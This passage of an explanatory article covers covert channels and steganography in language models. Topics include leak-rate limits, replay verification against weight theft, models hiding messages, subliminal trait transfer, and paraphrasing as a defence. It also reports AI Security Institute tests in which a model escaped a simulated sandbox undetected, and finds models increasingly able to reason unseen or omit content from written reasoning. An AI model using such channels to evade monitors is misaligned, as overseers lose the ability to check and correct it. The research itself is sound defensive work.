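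Some leaks are easy to block, such as a file that the program writes for its owner. Others use things that nobody designed for communication. For example, the program can send one bit at a time by opening or closing a file while its owner's program checks whether the file is in use. It can also signal by using the disk heavily, which slows down other programs. That signal is noisy, but a suitable code can get information through as long as the effect isn't zero.

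The owner also has to receive a bill, and the program can encode data in the amount. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills could reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take much more. His solution was to let the customer determine the bill by calculating it from published prices. The customer can likewise specify the program's visible effect on the system, and the operating system can slow the program down or add pointless disk accesses until its behaviour matches. This can use a lot of computing resources, so Lampson suggested limiting the channel's capacity instead for customers who can accept some leakage.

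### Tolerable rates in bits per second

The US Department of Defense adopted limits of this kind in its criteria for secure computers, which it published in 1983 and made a standard in 1985. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, distinguishes two types of covert channel. In a storage channel, one program changes something stored in the system and another reads it, directly or indirectly. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of shared resources and another detects the resulting change in response time.

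The guideline classes a rate above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It classes a rate below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. At 1 bit per second, a program could leak about 11 kilobytes a day. The guideline also recommends that, wherever possible, the system let administrators audit any channel that can exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

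Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, shows how to calculate these rates. One channel uses the operating system's table of open files. The sender either fills the table or leaves room in it, and the receiver finds out which by trying to open a file. On an IBM computer of the period, each bit took an average of 3.05 milliseconds to set, 12.1 to read and 6 to switch between the two programs, for a total of 21.15 milliseconds per bit, or 47 bits per second. A similar channel carried 0.57 bits per second because it relied on deleting directories, which was slow. The first channel is well above the acceptable rate, while the second is acceptable in most settings but fast enough to need auditing.

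An audit can show that someone may have used a channel, but generally not what they sent, since the sender can encrypt the message. An auditor also can't reliably tell a message from random noise. Gligor also notes that no specific policy justifies the thresholds of 1 and 0.1 bits per second, and that the right limit depends on the secret being protected.

### Adding noise and fixing the timing

Adding noise need not slow a system much if it affects something that honest users don't need. Many operating systems numbered new programs consecutively, so a receiver could start two programs and tell from their numbers whether the sender had started one in between. According to Gligor, this channel could carry 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random made the leak negligible and had almost no effect on performance. "Fuzzy time", which blurs the clock that programs can see, slowed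 a VAX computer by 5% to 6%. Running extra programs to disturb a channel could remove up to about 75% of its capacity, but also slowed the system for everyone else.

*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a case where security and performance conflict directly. In a shared database, an update goes through only if every user's copy accepts it. A user with access to secrets can send a 1 to a user without access by rejecting the update, or a 0 by accepting it. If nobody else ever rejects an update, each attempt carries one bit.

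Suppose there are 15 users, including these two, and the system adds noise by making copies reject 10% of updates at random. A 0 now gets through only if the other 13 copies all accept, which happens 25% of the time. The channel's capacity falls from 1 bit to 0.15 bits per attempt. But when nobody is cheating, all 15 copies are subject to the noise, so an honest user needs an average of 4.9 attempts to make one update.

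Adding noise to text lowers its quality. Suppose a message is hidden in choices between two equally likely words, and a filter swaps some of the words at random. As in the earlier coin-flip example, swapping 10% of them leaves 0.53 bits per choice, and swapping 25% leaves 0.19. To remove the channel completely, the filter has to make every choice by coin toss, even where one word fits slightly better.

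Taking away the model's choice is the counterpart of fixed timing. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the answers lose their variety.

### Where a language model has free choice

Like Lampson's bill, a chatbot's answer can't be blocked altogether, because it has to reach the user. The table lists the choices that could carry information. The payload in the first row uses Pang and Bai's measurements of chat models, and the other payloads are illustrations.

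| Choice | Possible payload | A way to restrict it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of tokens | 340 to 800 bits in 500 tokens | Fix the random numbers and check the result | Extra computation |
| Wording that the model itself prefers | 20 bits from 20 choices between two synonyms | Reword the answer | Lost precision |
| Length | 8 bits if 256 lengths are equally plausible | Pad or cut answers to standard lengths | Wasted or missing text |
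| Formatting | 5 bits from five yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a list | Impose one format | Less readable answers |
| Timing | 1 bit per token if each can arrive early or late | Send tokens at a steady pace | Slower answers |

The total payload isn't simply the sum of these, because the wording, length and formatting of an answer all depend on the tokens the model writes. Timing is separate and doesn't appear in a saved transcript.

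A model that writes 50 tokens per second could leak 34 to 80 bits per second through the random draw of tokens alone. That is far above the 1 bit per second that the Department of Defense considered acceptable. A large service runs many conversations at once, so its total leakage could be higher still.

### Checking the random draws

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose limiting this channel by replaying answers. They consider an attacker who controls the server running a model and wants to smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make it up. An outside accomplice can send the model any number of questions and read the answers.

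The random numbers that determine the tokens all come from one starting value, called the seed. A trusted system sets the seed and logs it with each question and answer. A separate server takes a random sample of the answers, recomputes the model's probabilities, and checks whether the seed produces the same tokens. As with Lampson's bill, someone other than the suspect program determines what the output should be. Users notice no loss of quality, because a randomly chosen seed still gives every token its normal probability.

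Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the verifier already has the full text and can process all the tokens in parallel. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) estimate in *DiFR* that this is three to five times as fast as normal generation. Checking every answer would therefore add roughly a fifth to a third to the computation.

If a replay always gave identical results, the seed would allow only one answer and the random draw could carry no hidden information. But computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends partly on how many requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one is chosen. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and that there were usually only two or three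 possibilities where they didn't. They also cite work showing that software can remove much of this variation on fixed hardware by always calculating in the same order. But large services often use several types of hardware.

An attacker can hide information in the remaining mismatches. To calculate an upper limit on how much, Rinberg and colleagues counted the tokens that the verifier would accept at each step. If it would accept only one, the attacker can't hide anything there. If it would accept eight, the attacker can hide at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. This limit applies to any encoding method.

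Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models on 500 real user prompts, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit on leakage was below 0.5% of the theoretical maximum of about 16 bits per token, which is enough to specify any token in the vocabulary. An attacker could therefore leak at most about 0.08 bits per token. They describe this as slowing theft by a factor of more than 200. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that unfavourable prompts reduce the factor to about 100.

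The factor of 200 compares the scheme with a server that can send any tokens, even gibberish, which a simple filter would catch. An attacker whose text must look like the model's normal output is limited to the entropy of that output, which was 0.7 to 1.6 bits per token in Pang and Bai's chat models. The scheme's 0.08 bits per token is lower than those rates by a factor of about 8 to 20.

The false positive rate is also unclear. It is given as below 10⁻², or one token in 100, in the paper's abstract, but as 10⁻²%, or one in 10,000, in the introduction. If errors were independent, almost every 500-token answer would contain a false alarm at the higher rate, and about one in twenty would at the lower rate. The charts use percentages, which suggests the lower figure is correct.

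The limit assumes that the attacker can't use timing or other side channels, alter the logs, or predict which answers the verifier will check. It also assumes that the attacker can't influence the seed. Otherwise, the server could try many seeds until one produced an answer that encoded the message, and that answer would still match its seed perfectly.

### Bulk theft and short messages

A leak rate that is tolerable for a large secret can be too high for a small one. Gligor describes a system that stores 10,000 satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would take an hour to leak 18 of them, less than 0.2% of the collection. If the system instead generates 64-bit encryption keys that are valid for eight hours, a channel of just 0.1 bits per second can leak a key in 11 minutes. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second for such a system, so that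 each key expires before all 64 bits can leak.

Even a channel with a capacity of zero can leak a short message. Moskowitz and Kang describe one in which the first bit takes one unit of time, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. The average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer, but the first four bits arrive within 15 units. They therefore recommend specifying not just the capacity but also how many bits the system may leak, how accurately and in how much time.

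A model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each contains 8 trillion bits. The next table compares stealing it with leaking a 128-bit key. It assumes that the service writes a terabyte of text per day, as in Rinberg and colleagues' example, and that the attacker can use all of it. At four bytes per token, a terabyte is about 250 billion tokens.

| Hidden bits per token | Tokens for the weights | Time for the weights | Tokens for the key |
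|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (any token allowed) | 500 billion | 2 days | 8 |
| 1 | 8 trillion | 32 days | 128 |
| 0.08 (with verification) | 100 trillion | 400 days | 1,600 |
| 0.03 | 267 trillion | 2.9 years | 4,267 |

At 0.08 bits per token, a model's weights may be out of date before a thief has extracted them all, but an encryption key still fits in a few long answers. A key can be worth as much as the weights. Rinberg and colleagues point out that someone who has copied an encrypted backup of a model needs only a small key to open it.

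Checking a random sample of answers also works better against bulk theft than against a message hidden in a single answer. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, checking 460 answers gives a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the whole message is in one answer, a verifier who checks 1% of the traffic will miss it 99% of the time.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried to detect slower leaks by combining evidence from many answers. Counting the answers with a mismatch isn't enough, because 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one. Their detector also considers how close the competing tokens were, since rounding usually changes the result only when they were almost tied. After each answer, it multiplies the new evidence into a running total, like the running product used to detect watermarks, and keeps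 the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%.

The tests covered attackers with and without access to the seed. An attacker who knows the seed can make the changes look more like rounding errors. The number of bits leaked before an alarm is calculated from the average length of honest answers.

| Model | Without the seed, bits per token | Median answers before alarm | Bits leaked by then | With the seed, highest rate tested | Detected within 250 answers |
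|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.105 | 6 | 130 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.159 | 10 | 500 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.183 | 9 | 740 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.120 | 14 | 470 | 0.030 | 0% |

The detector caught every attacker without the seed, but typically only after they had leaked enough bits for a 128-bit key. Against attackers with the seed, it did worst on the two models whose honest answers had the most mismatches. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could have leaked about 2,100 bits, or sixteen keys, in 250 answers without triggering an alarm. The detector raised no false alarms in these tests. Rinberg and colleagues' token-by-token check, set to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token, did so in nearly every honest series of answers and missed every attacker without the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine results across tokens,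 so this tests only one possible use of their method.

Changing the secret more often would help only if each secret expired before the attacker could send it. At 0.03 bits per token, a 128-bit key would have to change about every 4,000 tokens, but the service in the table writes almost 3 million tokens per second. Holding back each answer until the verifier approves it would stop the leaks that the verifier detects, but would delay answers for every user.

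Replay also can't detect a message that the model itself has learned to write, because the verifier runs the same model with the same seed and would get the same words.

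## What language models have been measured to hide

Measured payloads are much smaller when a language model hides information through its own choice of words than when a program does the hiding, as in the earlier tables. This is because those programs have access to the model's exact probabilities and control its random draws, while the model has neither advantage. It sets the probabilities, but separate software draws the token, so a particular word appears reliably only if the model gives it a probability close to 1. The model must also work out what to hide and find suitable words for it while still giving a sensible answer.

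### Hiding numbers without a program's help

*NEST* (Nascent Encoded Steganographic Thoughts) is a 2026 evaluation of how well models can hide information when prompted to. Its first version tested 28 models and its conference version tested 34. In the counting task, the model receives a known sequence of numbers and only has to hide it in ordinary text. In the reasoning tasks, the model must work out an intermediate result and hide it in text that answers an unrelated question.

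In the first version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hid the whole sequence correctly in 54% of trials with four digits and 54% with eight, but never with 16. In the conference version, it again succeeded in 54% of trials with four digits, but in 100% with sequences of eight single-digit numbers, so the result seems to depend on details of the test. The conference version also includes a figure of 92%, but this counts partial credit for individual numbers, which makes it a poorer guide to whether a complete message would get through.

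A digit has ten possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Eight digits carry at most 27 bits, or about three characters. The program that Pang and Bai tested could hide that much in 17 to 40 tokens of a chatbot's answer.

The true payload was lower than 27 bits because the digits formed a regular sequence. If the sequence always counts up by one, the first digit determines the other seven, which leaves at most 3.3 bits. If every trial uses the same sequence, the reader learns nothing. The counting task shows that the model can put the required digits in the right places, which it would have to do to send a message of its own.

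None of the 83 trials that required hidden mathematical reasoning succeeded, so the true success rate is probably below 3.5%. The conference version also compared hidden reasoning with filler tokens, which give a model more computation before it answers but contain no intermediate results. The filler worked better for every combination of model and task type. *NEST* concludes that the obstacle is having to reason and encode at the same time, since the models could encode when they didn't also have to reason.

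In 6 of 644 trials, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 explicitly refused to hide anything, yet its text contained part of a valid encoding. Short partial matches might arise by chance, but a refusal does not prove that the text contains no hidden information.

Claude Opus 4.5 is now more than a year old, and there are few comparable measurements of newer models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests from September 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer without writing any reasoning first. Astra scored 75% at hiding messages in one table and 61% in another, compared with 74% for the earlier GPT-5.5. It scored 92% or 85% at reading hidden messages, depending on the table, compared with 92% for GPT-5.5. Astra shows no clear improvement at either task, although the score on competition maths rose from 39% to 77%. The results don't include message lengths, so they can't be converted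 into bits.

A low score may also reflect a failure to read the message rather than a failure to hide it. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) explains that earlier studies commonly measured only whether a second model recovered the message. The paper also uses a program to check whether the message is in the text, and finds that some models have trouble extracting information that is there.

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, the prompt also gives the sender an encoding rule. If no prompt supplied a rule, two copies of a model would have to settle on the same one before they could leave messages for each other. In small experiments, training pressure has led models to develop hidden encodings.

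### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model's text can also carry a signal that nobody intended. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of numbers between 0 and 999. They discarded answers that contained anything else and kept 10,000 answers of up to ten numbers each. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these numbers. The student never saw the instruction about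 the animal. For comparison, they trained another copy on numbers from a model that had received no such instruction.

When asked for a favourite animal, the student models named their teacher's favourite more often than the comparison models did, though not for every animal. When van der Weijden and colleagues extended the experiment to politicians, the comparison version of Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher that favoured Trump named him in about 78%.

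Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the training data was computer code or written reasoning, and when the trait was misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding to skills. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% after training on unrelated data from a teacher that had learned the task. System prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, did not produce the same improvement. The students always remained worse than their teachers.

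A person reading number sequences from a panda-loving teacher model would notice nothing. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell these sequences from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would pick the teacher's 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the two kinds are not meaningfully separable.

That is true of single sequences, but pooling many sequences might still allow detection. If the 53% is not a chance result and the classifier's scores follow bell curves, about 1,200 of the 10,000 training sequences would be enough to detect the difference at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. Some difference must exist, because a student can't learn a preference from data distributed exactly like ordinary data. But detection would require comparison numbers from the same model without the trait, and a positive result wouldn't show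 that the trait was a love of pandas.

### Why a shared starting model matters

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains why imitation can transfer an unrelated trait. The theorem assumes that the teacher and student start with identical weights and that a small training step gives the teacher its trait. If the student then takes a small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its weights move towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them.

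Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let the matrix J describe how much each weight affects the outputs on number prompts. The teacher's outputs on those prompts then change by about JΔ. If the student minimises the squared difference from these outputs, its own weights change in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is proportional to

ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which is a square and so can't be negative. If it is greater than zero, a small enough step also makes the student better at the task that gave the teacher its trait.

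For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Its preference for owls is 2a + b, and its tendency to write a certain number is a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a to 0.2 and b to 0.1, so its preference for owls rises to 0.5 and, as a side effect, its tendency to write the number rises to 0.3. The student is trained only to match that 0.3, which raises both of its weights to 0.15. Its preference for owls rises to 0.45, although its training data never mentioned owls.

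In a different model, the liking for owls might equal a − 2b. The same training on numbers would then lower it to −0.15. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar explanation for real models, in which the teacher and student must share the internal structures that link a preference to particular changes in output.

The theorem applies to small steps and a student that learns directly from the teacher's outputs. In the animal experiment, the teacher got its trait from an instruction, and the student saw only sampled numbers. The theorem therefore helps explain the result but doesn't guarantee it.

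Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, which suggested that transfer required shared starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this with small models whose training histories are public. It counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison model did, and measured the gain among those students in percentage points.

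| Teacher and student | Pythia, students above every comparison | Pythia, median gain | OLMo, students above every comparison | OLMo, median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different training data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same training data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

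For Pythia, "different training data" means the same texts in another order, while for OLMo it means another collection of texts. Transfer occurred even between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, with a median gain of 2.5 points among the 14% of students that beat the comparison models. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting model, but without one the effect is usually small. The medians overstate the effect in the weaker conditions because they leave out every student that failed to beat the comparison models.

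Companies often train a smaller model on a larger one's full next-token distributions instead of sampled text. The distributions contain much more information per token, and Tang and colleagues found that the transfer needed less training when they were used. A few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Part of the signal was less hidden than in sampled text, because the teacher's distributions gave more probability to animal words even where the text mentioned no animals. Removing those words from the training target greatly reduced the transfer.

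### Where the effect weakens or disappears

Subliminal learning depends on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. Before training, Qwen named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, it named them 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

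Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, so transfer does not require LoRA in every model. But Pythia-160M has only about a fortieth as many weights as the Qwen model.

The system prompt matters as much as the rank. Nief and colleagues trained one student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student named wolves 97.9% of the time, but with Qwen's usual prompt it did so only 0.9% of the time. A safety test that uses a different system prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss an inherited trait.

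Some models barely show the effect. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in Ministral 8B, and Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1. Even in Qwen, student models became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers when their teacher models preferred those animals. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did. The training can also visibly damage a model. About 99% of Qwen's answers about animals were valid single-animal answers before training, but only about half were afterwards.

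### A signal without a chosen message

In subliminal learning, instructing a model to love owls slightly changes the probabilities of many of the numbers it generates, because the same weights produce both the preference and the numbers. Training a similar student model on those numbers shifts its weights in a way that reproduces the preference. Unlike in steganography, nobody encodes or decodes a message with a key or codebook, and the student never extracts the word "owl" from the numbers.

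The teacher can't freely choose what it transmits either. Asking for a preference for elephants made the student less fond of them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer between 30 favourite colours and found that a student often becomes more likely to name colours related to its teacher's favourite. Similar colours rise together early in training and separate more later. A code with one signal for each colour would not produce this pattern.

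Payload is an awkward measure for such a signal, but a rough calculation shows that it uses very little of the available capacity. Picking one of ten animals takes 3.3 bits. The training set contains up to 100,000 numbers, so the rate is about 0.00003 bits per number, whereas a random number between 0 and 999 has 10 bits of entropy. When van der Weijden and colleagues reduced the numbers from three digits to one, the maximum entropy fell to 3.3 bits per number, but the effect became stronger for most animals, so the entropy ceiling on steganography evidently doesn't limit it.

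Researchers disagree about where in the data the signal lies. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with independent random ones that appeared with the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo, so in Pythia much of the signal lay in which numbers were common. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. The results may differ because the earlier experiments used models trained to follow instructions, while Tang and colleagues used models without that training.

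A model can pick up another model's traits without seeing any of its text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had one model, the judge, score the answers of another, the student, and trained the student using those scores as the reward. Some of the judge's traits passed to the student, but not when the differences between judges' scores were removed. The transfer worked for only some pairs of traits.

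A reader gains nothing from the signal in a list of numbers just by reading the list, so a test of the text's usefulness would have to include training a model on that text.

### Reasoning that never appears in the text

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. On December 2, 2026, AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

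One of these properties is that models need to write down difficult reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

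*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar figure with a wider range of tasks. It estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra gets tasks right half the time when they take a human 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. This estimate is very rough. Astra had nearly perfect scores on ten of the tests, so the calculation adds ten imaginary sets of longer tasks on which it would score zero. Without them, the estimate is two and a half hours.

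Recent models also have more control over the reasoning they do write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described the lack of such control as reassuring for safety. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content when told to, though the models still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave content out of their reasoning in normal use.

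AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

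A monitor is much less effective if it can't read a model's reasoning. In one set of sabotage tests, Astra itself acted as the monitor and caught 54% of the cases from actions alone and 99% when it could also read the chain of thought, at a false positive rate of 1.5%.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers including Pachocki found that models that get better at predicting text during pretraining also get better at reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

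A model doesn't need a hidden channel for reasoning it never writes down. In the September tests, adding 500 meaningless counting tokens to the question raised Astra's score on competition maths by 12 points. Those tokens contained no encoded reasoning, because the extra reasoning took place in the model's internal calculations. To pass the result to another model or to a later session, the model would still have to put it in text or use some other channel.

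## Finding or destroying hidden messages without decoding them

A monitor who can't decode a hidden message can still destroy it by rewriting the text, or check for it by testing whether the text helps the model that wrote it more than it helps another reader. Unlike the classifiers used in steganalysis, neither method requires a sample of normal text.

### Why chains of thought have no normal sample

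Nobody can certify a sample of a model's reasoning as free of hidden content, so no sample is a guaranteed clean baseline for comparison. A model that has learned to hide content will also hide it in the baseline sample, and an older version of the model may reason differently for reasons unrelated to hidden content.

Some researchers ask another language model whether a chain of thought looks suspicious or illegible. Anwar and colleagues object that hidden content can look ordinary and strange text can be harmless. For example, OpenAI's o3 sometimes used odd words in its reasoning, and it is unclear whether they carried meaning for the model or were a by-product of training.

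### What paraphrasing removes

A paraphrasing program replaces the writer's word choices with its own. If "big" stands for 0 and "large" for 1, the program's choice of word replaces the sender's, and the receiver reads that instead. A signal in the meaning is harder to remove because an accurate paraphrase has to preserve it. For example, the sender could signal by describing the same fact favourably or unfavourably.

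Anwar and colleagues tested this with summaries of loan applications. They trained copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to put a cue to the applicant's nationality in each summary and to accept or reject applicants based on the summary alone. In their artificial data, nationality determined the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. The original model paraphrased 1,000 summaries for each cue, with either light instructions or instructions to thoroughly change the formatting, wording and sentence structure. Before paraphrasing, the trained models made the right decision every time.

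| Cue | Where it lies | Right decisions after light paraphrase | After thorough paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | Formatting | 100% | 61% |
| Lists with numbers or dashes | Formatting | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | Wording | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | Wording | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or one with invented risks | Meaning | 100% | 95% |
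| Favourable or unfavourable view of the same facts | Meaning | 100% | 100% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so the light paraphrase fully removed only one of the six cues. An accuracy of 38% doesn't mean that the cue was gone, because reversing every decision would make a reader right 62% of the time.

The thorough paraphrase also damaged the text. A language model that compared the summaries before and after found lost or altered content in 16% of them, versus 3% for the light paraphrase. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. In another, 12 years became "a decade and a half". Anwar and colleagues also paraphrased summaries without a cue and gave them to a model trained on ordinary summaries. Its overall accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%, but its accuracy on applications it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59%, because vague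 wording had hidden some of the applicants' financial problems.

*Conceptual Steganography* (2026) studied signals hidden in the content of reasoning steps, which survive ordinary paraphrasing. Instructing the paraphraser to remove the feature that carried the signal reduced the share of messages received correctly by 58 to 72 percentage points. To give that instruction, a monitor would first have to know or guess the feature.

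### How many bits get through

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden information survives a paraphrase. They used six schemes to hide random messages in answers from GPT-4 and other models of the time, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the answers, and then tried to recover the messages. The paraphrased answers almost always retained fewer than 2 bits each, or at most about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a 128-bit key would take about 43 kilobytes, or roughly 7,000 words. Without paraphrasing, the best schemes could hide the key in about 190 tokens of a chatbot's answer.

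These averages can hide occasional large leaks. Roger and Greenblatt counted a message as received only if every bit was right, and assumed that any other result was pure noise. If a fraction f of n-bit messages arrives intact, the average payload is then

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)]

which is close to fn for long messages. If 5% of 30-bit messages get through, C is only 1.2 bits, yet one answer in twenty delivers the whole message. The two schemes that got more than 1 bit through on average did use 30-bit messages, though they also lowered the quality of the answers most.

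A few bits can change a model's behaviour. In another experiment, Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5 to agree with users' political views, which it had to infer from indirect clues. Its answers matched the user's views 54% of the time without any intermediate reasoning, and 80% of the time when it could record an intermediate result by choosing among 18 innocent-looking opening sentences. That choice carries at most 4.2 bits.

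Paraphrasing had little effect on the quality of maths explanations but lowered the scores of answers to general instructions by 8%. GPT-4 scored both against reference answers, and the maths scores did not depend on whether the final result was right. At 2023 prices, using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GPT-4 added about 5% to the cost and 50% to the waiting time.

The paraphraser has to be weaker than the model it checks, because one that can decode the hidden message might also preserve it. But a weak paraphraser may be unable to determine whether two lines of code can be safely swapped, or to replace an unusual example with an equally good one. Roger and Greenblatt warn that this could become a serious problem if the best models become much more capable than the best model that can't use steganography.

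Paraphrasing also works less well if the sender can adapt to it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) discusses paraphrasing a model's reasoning during training, before the model continues from it. This should encourage plain language, since the model does worse if the paraphraser misunderstands its reasoning. But the model may learn a code that survives paraphrasing, as two models did in an experiment that trained them against a paraphraser. The *Roadmap* suggests training with one paraphraser and using a very different one in deployment. *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that paraphrasing reduced the recovery of hidden messages between current AI agents from 98.8% to 45%, but that recovery reached 75% to 87.5% when the agents had time to adapt.

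### Watermarks after paraphrasing

A watermark can survive heavier rewriting than a message of the same length because it repeats one fact throughout the text. In the red-green scheme, as *SemStamp* (2023) explains, changing a token also changes the green list for the next one. A token therefore still counts as evidence only if both it and the token before it survive. If a paraphrase replaces 30% of the tokens at random, 49% of neighbouring pairs stay intact. The surplus of green tokens falls by about half, so the detector needs about four times as much text. If 75% of the tokens were originally green, the length needed to reach z = 4 rises from 64 tokens to about 270.

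*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether a watermark could still be detected after people paraphrased the text. For almost all the writers, the detector reached z = 4 after about 800 tokens. About 250 tokens were enough for two writers who left more of the watermark intact, while one strong paraphraser didn't write enough text for the detector to find the watermark. A paraphrased paragraph is therefore likely to escape detection, but a long essay may not. *SemStamp* proposes basing the watermark on the text's meaning, which a paraphraser is supposed to preserve.

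### Training on paraphrased reasoning

Anthropic has used paraphrasing to test whether a model hides reasoning in its wording. If it does, a second model should learn less from paraphrased reasoning than from the originals. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct chains of thought on maths problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Roger then took two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, which had not yet learned to reason at length, and trained one on the originals and the other on the paraphrases.

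The two copies scored almost the same on a standard set of maths problems. In a discussion with readers, Roger estimated how much hidden reasoning could still be present. Paraphrasing had probably broken at least a fifth of any link between wording and reasoning, so hidden reasoning could add at most five times the difference in accuracy between the copies. Roger put this limit at about 7 percentage points, which implies that the copies differed by about 1.4 points. Written reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points. Roger would be very concerned about a difference of 5 points, which by the same argument would allow hidden reasoning to add up to 25 points.

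The limit depends heavily on the estimate that the paraphraser broke a fifth of the link. If it had broken only 3%, the same 1.4 points would allow hidden reasoning worth 47 points, or nearly all the benefit. Anwar and colleagues adapted their instructions for light paraphrasing from Roger's, and five of their six cues at least partly survived it. But they planted the cues deliberately, and they acknowledge that there may be less room for such signals in maths than in loan summaries.

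A small difference could therefore mean that the paraphrases still contained the code, or that the base model failed to learn the code from either set of examples, although the original model used it. Hidden reasoning might also have helped the original model find better methods during training, which the base model then learned from the paraphrases in plain language.

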